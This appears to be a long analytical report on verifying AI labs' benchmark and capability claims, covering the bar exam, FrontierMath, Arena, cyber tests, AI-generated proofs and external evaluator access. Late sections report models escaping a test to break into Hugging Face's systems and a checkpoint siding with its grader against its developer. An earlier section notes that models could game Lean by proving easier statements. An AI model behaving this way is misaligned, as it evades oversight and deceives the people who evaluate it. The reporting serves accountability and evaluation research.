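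The organization that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for the percentile it reported. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for its possible source. The researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam had mentioned in a footnote that it was approaching the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam. The best-known charts come from Illinois, which gave its own similar exam until 2019. Its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. However, most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time takers. On a July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

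About 23% of July takers are also repeating the exam, so Martínez estimated how GPT-4 compares with first-timers alone. Their average score is 287.6. He assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out its width from New York's pass rate:

σ = (x − μ) / z,

where σ is the standard deviation, x the pass mark, μ the average, and z the point on a standard bell curve with the same share of people below it as failed the exam. His results imply a σ of about 35 points. GPT-4 was therefore (298 − 287.6) / 35, or about 0.3 standard deviations above average, which is the 62nd percentile. To compare it with people who passed, he removed everyone below 270, about 31% of first-timers. GPT-4 beat (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or about 45%, of those who remained.

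| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers in Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez also reran the multiple-choice half and got almost exactly the announced score. GPT-4 averaged 75.6% correct over his 50 runs, compared with 75.7% over the original 18 runs. Its score fell to 70.9% when the prompt just asked it to answer the question. With sample questions and answers in the prompt, it scored 79.5%, which converts to 164 points, 6 more than OpenAI announced.

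GPT-4's score on the bar exam essays is less certain. The graders were lawyers, but they had no training in marking bar exams. They reported no formal marking guide, and at first they knew which essays the model had written. They compared GPT-4's essays with good answers published by Maryland's examiners, who did not say what marks those answers had received.

OpenAI had called its percentile estimates conservative, but its estimate for the bar exam was not. GPT-4 still improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5, regardless of which group of test-takers is used for comparison. Among first-time takers, GPT-3.5 was at about the 2nd percentile.

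### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI created with professional mathematicians. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored "a shade over 25%" when OpenAI demonstrated it in December 2024, while GPT-4 and Gemini were solving less than 2% of the problems. OpenAI released o3 the following April. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch AI tested the released model and published a score of about 10% on 18 April.

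Chance can't explain that gap. Our World in Data lists 300 problems in the main part of the original benchmark. The standard error of a 25% score on 300 questions is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 300) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

The standard error for a 10% score is about 1.7 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, and the gap was five times that. Even if the December test had used only half as many problems, the gap would still be nearly four times the standard error. A 2-point lead on the same test would mean very little. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) argues that researchers often claim to have the best model based on such small differences in average scores.

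Different test settings may explain part of the gap. OpenAI's December announcement showed two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one above 25%. Epoch AI didn't know what produced the higher score, which could have come from much more computing power, extra tools or a different scaffold.

The number of attempts can matter just as much. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task and gets four independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is

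1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, or 76%.

A company that counts a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds could therefore announce 76% for a model that scores 30% in an outsider's single run, if the attempts were independent, and both numbers would be accurate. Real gains are usually smaller because attempts are not independent. A model that always solves the same 30% of tasks and always fails the rest would still score 30% after four attempts. With four attempts, GPT-6 Astra's score on taking apart software rose from 88.0% to 99.2%, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to 99.98%. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and concluded that 100 more attempts would not reveal many more problems it could solve.

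The model had changed too. Candid.Technology reports that, according to OpenAI's Wenda Zhou, the company had optimized the released o3 for speed and everyday use. A separate test by ARC Prize supports this explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 did significantly worse on ARC Prize's puzzles than the December preview. Epoch AI had also updated the FrontierMath problems in the meantime. Outsiders can't tell how much of the 15-point gap came from the model, the settings or the problems, because OpenAI never sold the version it had demonstrated.

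OpenAI's role in the benchmark made people more suspicious of the result. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems, and had access to all the solutions except those for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalizing. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI did not mention that OpenAI had the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admitted it should have been more open with them. Readers needed to know about OpenAI's access when they first saw the 25% score, although the access does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers.

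Both o3 scores also came from a faulty test. The benchmark had 350 problems, including an extra-hard set of 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a June 2026 update corrected 135 of them and removed another 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected version, though the ranking of models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the main set. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had estimated that the models of the time could probably solve less than 70% of the problems, even with all their attempts combined. Errors in the old answer key may have contributed to that apparent limit. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that models reached 94% by September. The 25% that OpenAI announced for o3 was higher than the score of the model its customers got in April 2025, but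 models on sale little more than a year later had far surpassed it.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. On the scale it uses, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

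When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a rating that put the Maverick model second on Arena's leaderboard. That rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, while developers could download only the ordinary version. Meta's announcement did call the rated model experimental, but many readers missed this. The ordinary Maverick ranked around 32nd when Arena tested it. This is harder to excuse than OpenAI's demonstration of an o3 model months before the product was finished, because Meta advertised one model's ranking at the moment it released another.

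Meta's score for the ordinary Maverick on GPQA Diamond, a conventional exam, held up better. Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch AI measured 67%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena in a single month before the Llama 4 release. Google, OpenAI and Amazon had also done extensive private testing. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

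Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. If 27 identical variants each get a rating with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this effect with simulations and by submitting several variants of their own.

Arena disputed parts of the study, saying that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases and that any company may test several variants beforehand. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argued that the selection bias vanishes quickly as new votes come in. Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the model's rating "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was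 disappointed that Arena's first response did not address companies choosing the best of dozens of unpublished scores.

Arena is right about luck, since fresh votes on the released model would gradually remove the 20 points in the example. But if one of the 27 variants writes in a style that voters especially like, it will keep its high rating, and that rating may reveal little about how well it can program or do mathematics.

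Companies can also learn voters' tastes from the prompts and votes that the site shares with them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts.

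Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. Their main recommendations would be fair to Cohere's rivals as well. They want Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to a fixed number of private tests at once, such as three.

### Claude Mythos Preview and software flaws

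Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, were harder to test because only selected organizations could use the model. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic described this as a leap in ability, but some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating.

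Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence two months later and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. An attacker needs both. They might first spot a line of code that can corrupt a computer's memory, then work out the exact input that lets them take control.

Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index of exploitation ability. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). This was not a fully independent re-test, because Epoch AI compiled existing scores, some of them from Anthropic. But Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran its own tests of Mythos, also found an improvement.

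Most benchmarks in the index score a single attempt, but OpenAI allows up to 16 on its simulated company networks. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in 16 attempts 99.7% of the time, so readers can't compare the raw percentages directly.

Epoch AI found that people who had concluded Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 weren't necessarily wrong, because testers had used two versions under the name Mythos Preview. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. The confusion over names made Anthropic's claim look weaker than it was. Several of the first benchmarks used to compare the models were also too easy for both to show much difference.

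It is less clear whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Among 21 major organizations, the number of serious flaws disclosed in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. Epoch AI later counted about 1,500 in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much to run them.

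The code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and rated Mythos as highly as elite security researchers, although Mythos found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

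Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. It thought Mythos had probably improved more at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious than at finding them, which would still save engineers a lot of time. A fairer test of its ability to find flaws would give Mythos and an older model the same code and budget.

### How often announced scores hold up

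People remember these cases partly because they led to disputes, so the cases are a poor guide to how often companies' scores are wrong. A more systematic comparison by Epoch AI found that announced scores on GPQA Diamond matched independent ones. It covered the best model Epoch AI had tested from each of eight companies.

| Model | Announced score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
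| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

(Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that the company endorsed.)

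None of the differences is statistically significant. Epoch AI's standard errors are 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could miss an exaggeration of 4 points for any one model. But the announced scores are only 0.7 points higher on average, which makes it unlikely that companies routinely inflate this score by much.

Larger gaps do occur, even on this test. Anthropic reported 65% for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points. Epoch AI thinks the settings differed, but testers often don't report their prompts and temperatures, so it couldn't confirm this.

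*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a broader study by Sam Donahue for the SPAR research fellowship programme, matched 194 company-reported scores with independent scores for the same model and benchmark. The companies' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). This gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

That average is a rough estimate. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that a language model helped match the names of models and benchmarks, and that only 15 benchmarks had enough data. The project's own audit found 27 problems with the method. The page's example of a typical pair is a model whose two GPQA Diamond scores differ by 0.2 points, which is hard to reconcile with an average difference of 5.

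Even if the 5-point difference is right, it could arise without dishonesty, because a company usually knows which prompt, scaffold and effort setting suit its model best, while an independent tester may use the same setup for every model. Neither comparison shows that a company invented a score, but neither could rule it out, since a small invented improvement would look the same as the gain from a slightly better prompt.

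Most announced scores have no second score to compare them with. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had scores from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. Some of those differences must be due to chance, because the threshold isn't adjusted for the number of questions in a test.

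Third-party evaluations are uncommon for open-weight models too. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on such models and found that only 8 included any. In 22 of the reports, the developers had copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other publications, so a claimed lead could come from a better model or from a different way of testing it.

Scores rarely come with the settings that would help explain these gaps. Reuel and colleagues found 180 combinations of model and benchmark with scores from both the developer and an independent tester. The independent testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings needed to rerun a test, such as the temperature and maximum answer length, while the developers' records contained none.

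## Results that can be checked without the model

Missing test settings matter much less when a model produces a mathematical proof, because readers can check the proof itself. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes some work, but anyone told they are 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The check is the same whether the factors came from a mathematician, a secret model or a guess. In 2026, closed models produced a large amount of new mathematics, and outsiders could verify much of it without access to the models.

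### Two conjectures that models disproved

The Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is about polynomial maps. These are rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small regions, is

1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1

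at every point. Another polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), undoes it. The conjecture was that a polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can always be undone by another polynomial map.

The Jacobian conjecture turned out to be false. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*. A reader can check the counterexample by working out nine derivatives, confirming that the determinant is constant, and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map has no inverse. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that the example is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. The counterexample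 also works in every higher dimension if the map leaves the extra coordinates unchanged.

The other conjecture took experts to check. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid, a typical point has 4 others at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, four along the grid lines and eight diagonally, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid until the distance 5 becomes 1 therefore triples the number of pairs one unit apart. With better choices of distance, this number grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough.

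OpenAI announced on 20 May that an unreleased model had disproved an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the company described it as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning…* (May 2026). They had to follow a difficult argument but didn't need to run the model.

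### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a newer unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Readers might want to know whether the results are true and new, how much people helped, and how often the model succeeds. They can answer some of these questions much better than others from the release.

| Question | What an outsider needs | What OpenAI released |
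|---|---|---|
| Is the result true? | The proof | All 722 manuscripts, about 45% with some Lean code |
| Is it new? | Earlier literature, and ideally the training data | No training data |
| How much did people contribute? | Prompts and full transcripts | Prompts and summaries of the reasoning for ten results |
| How often does the model succeed? | A count of all attempts | A total of about 4,000 problems |

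### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how people use it to write precise definitions, statements and proofs, and notes that its library, Mathlib, already holds a large body of verified mathematics. To prove that there are infinitely many primes, someone would first write the statement "for every whole number n, there is a prime p that is at least n" in Lean's language. They would then write a proof, which Lean breaks down into small steps. Lean rejects the proof if any step does not follow from the earlier ones and the accepted axioms, so the writer cannot skip steps by saying that the rest follows from standard arguments.

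Readers can then rely on the proof without reading it, but they still have to read the statement. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no such primes exist. A model that has to produce an accepted proof could exploit this by stating something easier than the real theorem.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, recommends several tests before anyone relies on Lean code written by AI. By 12 November nobody had systematically applied them to the Lean code for OpenAI's manuscripts. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the post reports that the code does not state the manuscript's main theorem for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code (13%). One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its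 Lean code is only a corollary from the manuscript. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and the post's guess is that the company published before some of the code was finished.

The check is very strong when the statement is short and uses standard definitions. One of the manuscripts takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the primes are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so there is little room for rigging. A mathematician can read the nine lines and leave the 199 pages to Lean. (The full Riemann hypothesis is a stronger statement, which puts all the important zeros on a single line.)

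Lean is also software and can have bugs. In August, its developers published a report on a soundness bug in its core, which could in principle have let Lean accept a false proof. Such a bug is a reason to recheck important proofs on a corrected version, which anyone can do because the code is public.

Human readers have to check the manuscripts that have no Lean code. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of these because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). OpenAI also revised 14 others, mostly to repair proofs or to correct and clarify statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised and suspected that people would find more errors.

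Three withdrawals out of 722 is only 0.4%, but that count was taken after one day and is a poor guide to the final number. Errors can also spread, because some manuscripts build on others. One proves that no algorithm can decide, for each equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that this proof depends on two other new results from the same release.

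### How often the model succeeds

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports. The success rate is therefore

372 / 4,000 = 0.093, or about 9%.

Outsiders can calculate this only because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. In May, the company had said only that it tested its model on "a collection of Erdős problems". Adamczewski and Bloom quote a lecture in which Tao complained that with AI in mathematics, "Successes are announced and failures are not."

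The 9% includes partial progress. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI presents 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted.

A success rate also depends on how hard the problems are. Leech and colleagues compare the October figure with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A newer model is unlikely to be five times worse at mathematics, so the problems or the procedure probably differed. Without the full list of 4,000 problems, outsiders cannot judge whether experts had tried and failed for decades to solve a typical problem or had given it little attention.

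The amount of effort behind the results also matters. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent, so those were not selected from many attempts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, but this covers only the successes. If each of the 4,000 problems had taken three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each problem solved or advanced. The zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure and probably took far more computing.

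Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test that avoids most of these issues. Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, picked 68 of the 652 that were open for their interest and difficulty. Five models each got $300 per problem and had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for Astra runs from about 0.4% to 10%. Because this interval is wide and the model behind the October manuscripts worked on different problems, the score doesn't show that Astra is worse than that model.

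### How much people helped

A correct proof is little evidence of who had the ideas. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, an internal version of Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. Finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens. The division of labour is reasonably clear, but outsiders need the transcripts to confirm that nobody supplied a crucial hint.

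OpenAI published the prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten of October's results. A summary is much less useful than a transcript, since it can leave out failed approaches. Protecting trade secrets is as weak a reason to withhold the other prompts as it is to withhold benchmark prompts.

Some mathematicians want companies to go further. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) sets out recommendations from AGMAI, an advisory group that OpenAI helped to assemble, and draws on more than 600 survey replies from mathematicians. It stresses the tradition that mathematicians understand the arguments they publish, verify them themselves and take responsibility for them. AGMAI also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed some of the group's advice on publication but rejected this request, saying that testing internal models helps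 it develop tools for scientists.

### Mossel's argument about novelty

Elchanan Mossel, a mathematician at MIT, thinks that secrecy makes it impossible to settle whether a model's discovery is its own. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) writes that a model that produces an impressive result may have reasoned its way to something new or repeated someone else's work without credit. Telling these apart requires searching the training data, which no major commercial developer makes public. Even with the data, a search could miss an earlier proof written in different words or another language.

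Mossel also describes how an honest researcher can be misled. The researcher asks the model whether a result is already known, the model replies that it could not find it, and the researcher then publishes it as new. For a discovery credited to an AI system to count as scientifically valid, Mossel wants four things made public:

- the exact code used to train the model
- the full training data, indexed and searchable
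- the model's architecture and weights
- the complete log of prompts and responses that led to the discovery

He considers the data probably the most important. Without these materials, he argues, claims that models reason cannot be refuted, and so do not meet the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement for a scientific claim.

The argument is weaker for famous problems than for obscure ones. The claim that a proof is new is refutable in Popper's sense, because a single earlier copy would refute it. Scientific American reports that one proof from the company Axiom Math turned out to be a misrepresented literature search. But nobody seems to have found an earlier source for the unit distance disproof or the Jacobian counterexample. Mathematicians had worked on both problems for decades, and anyone who came across the Jacobian example could have checked it within minutes. It is hard to believe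 that the example sat unnoticed on a web page until a model memorized it.

An unnoticed source is much more likely for a minor lemma in a specialized field. In 2025, GPT-5 gave two computer scientists a coding-theory proof that had been in print for nearly three years, and both were experts on the problem. For results like that, Mossel is right that a failed literature search leaves real doubt.

A proof can also be neither copied nor entirely new. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Tao's description of a spectrum, in which some solutions are already in the literature and others recombine known techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. Human mathematicians often recombine techniques too, and journals judge whether their work is new without knowing everything the authors have read. Full access to the training data would help identify copied proofs, but people would still disagree about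 how original a recombination is.

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, puts less weight on where a proof came from. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries. This seems right about the value of a theorem. If the unit distance disproof did come from a forgotten manuscript, mathematicians would still have learned something new. The origin matters more for crediting the forgotten author and for predicting what the model can do next, because a model that found one old manuscript may be no help with a problem that nobody has solved.

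Mossel's list is also too demanding as a general rule. A company could not publish its weights and training data and keep its model closed. But it could publish transcripts, or search its own data for the key steps of a proof and report what it found. Mossel himself suggests comparing how well models answer questions about older and newer knowledge.

### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had solved the questions without publishing the answers, and they kept the answers encrypted until 13 February, so no model could have found their proofs online before then.

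The February exercise showed how hard it is to interpret results when companies run the test themselves. OpenAI tried all ten problems with an internal model, and acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that people chose the best of several attempts for some problems. According to an article from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organizers found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet and could not always tell how much of the work people had done.

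The First Proof organizers therefore ran the second round themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses that academic teams had built around public models. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them, and a proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. For 7 of the 10 problems, at least one system produced a proof that passed. The project accepts donations from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but does not use them to pay its editorial board.

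The second round gives better evidence of originality than most company announcements. One system solved a problem about random processes that had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks, and its proof, which differed from theirs, impressed the graders. Their proof was also unpublished, so the system is unlikely to have simply copied its answer.

Another problem supports Mossel's concern about credit. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently published a proof about how short and wide a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. He set a variant that nobody could answer just by quoting his theorem. The answer was secret, but the closely related paper was already in the literature. Three systems solved the problem by adapting his proof, and some followed it almost line by line, down to the labels B, T, D and H. Two did not cite his paper, and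 the third cited it only as background for a different part. The graders passed the proofs because the mathematics was right, but wrote that a journal would probably have rejected such a paper from a human author.

The graders also noticed that the systems tended to explain routine steps in great detail and rush through the hardest ones. On a probability problem, two systems relied on a pair of lemmas and cited papers that did not contain them, which a reader who checked only the easy steps would have missed.

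The third round, in October, used new problems and stricter scoring that penalized wrong answers. The results in the table come from the project's press release (First Proof, 2026).

| System | Round | Problems solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | June | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| ProofCouncil, an academic harness | June | 7 of 10 | about $3,200 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 7 of 10 | $36 |
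| ProofCouncil, mainly using Astra | October | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| Humanize, using the open-weight Kimi K3 | October | 0 of 10 | about $2,000 |

Every problem in the October round was solved by at least one system. Citations had improved, but the graders still found them adequate in only 4 of Astra's 10 solutions. Kimi K3, the open-weight system, did far worse than the closed ones, although it might have done better with a different harness.

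These rates are more informative than the 9% from OpenAI's release, because First Proof published every problem, solution and grader's report, including the failures. But they cover only a particular kind of problem. For the June round, the organizers asked for questions with proofs of at most eight pages and first tried them on several public models, not including ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. None of those models solved any of the final ten. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's score of 5 out of 10 may therefore understate how well it would do on ordinary research questions with proofs of that length, and it is weak evidence of how it would do on problems that need a 199-page proof.

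First Proof tests only publicly available models and harnesses built on them, and its organizers turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal models. The October round therefore did not include the model that wrote OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Outsiders can check that model's proofs, but OpenAI would have to give them access to the model before they could measure how often it succeeds on problems they choose.

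## Outside testers with privileged access

Companies give a few outsiders privileged access, which lets them test models before release or in versions that customers can't buy. These testers include security firms, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and METR, a nonprofit that studies whether companies might lose control of their AI agents. They usually sign confidentiality terms, and the company often has some say over what they publish. The Microsoft researchers who tried the early GPT-4 also had privileged access, but the groups above more often run fixed sets of tasks and count the failures.

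METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 through the API before its release in June, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few harder tasks ready. It judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic had shared "a small amount of additional evidence" supporting the judgement that the model was roughly on trend, but METR's summary does not describe this evidence. METR added that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

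### What each level of access allows

A tester's conclusions depend on how much of the model the company makes accessible, what it explains about the model, and how much time it allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these as three separate kinds of access. The table draws mainly on that paper.

| What testers get | What they can establish |
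|---|---|
| Text from the product on sale | How often the product succeeds with its filters in place |
| Text from a version without safeguards | What the model can do when nothing makes it refuse |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it failed at a task or declined to try |
| Word probabilities and some internal numbers | More precise scores from fewer samples |
| Weights, with permission to fine-tune | Abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out |
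| Company documents and staff | How the company trained, tested and monitored the model |

Most outside testers get only a model's text output, sometimes with its reasoning, and almost never get the weights. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a research group's digest of the field, the developers of one secure testing system know of no company that has given an evaluator a leading model's weights so that the test questions could stay secret.

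Even with a finished model's weights, testers can't see how its behaviour developed. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, wants outsiders to examine versions saved during training, along with the training data and the company's responses to warning signs. It expects some bad behaviour to appear partway through training and then become hidden. Apollo has already tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. MINT reports that in one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with whatever was grading it, against its developer's preferences, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. A tester with access to only one of these versions would have missed the change.

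Company documents can reveal things that prompting a model would not. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report, including five passages missing from the public version, and METR asked the company more than two dozen questions. Anthropic has since widened METR's access, announcing on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, according to Kanehiro Akinai (2026) in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Anthropic cannot veto METR's published risk analysis under this arrangement.

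The company still sets the limits of outside testers' access. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, as MINT notes. OpenAI addressed that question itself and reported that training had reinforced complex cheating.

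### Two Astra models on a simulated network

AISI described its latest test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. This one imitates a company's network, with hardened defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research in the process. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

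AISI also reported that OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than intended. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could use Astra to break into a well-guarded company. AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical". OpenAI applies that rating to a model that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

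The security firm Irregular also found an improvement when it worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on a different set of challenges, which use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's setup error can't have affected those numbers. Together, the two tests are good evidence that Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessor, but neither measures its success rate against real companies with people watching their networks.

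### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the danger that the company's models are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It broke its argument into eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation it listed was that models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

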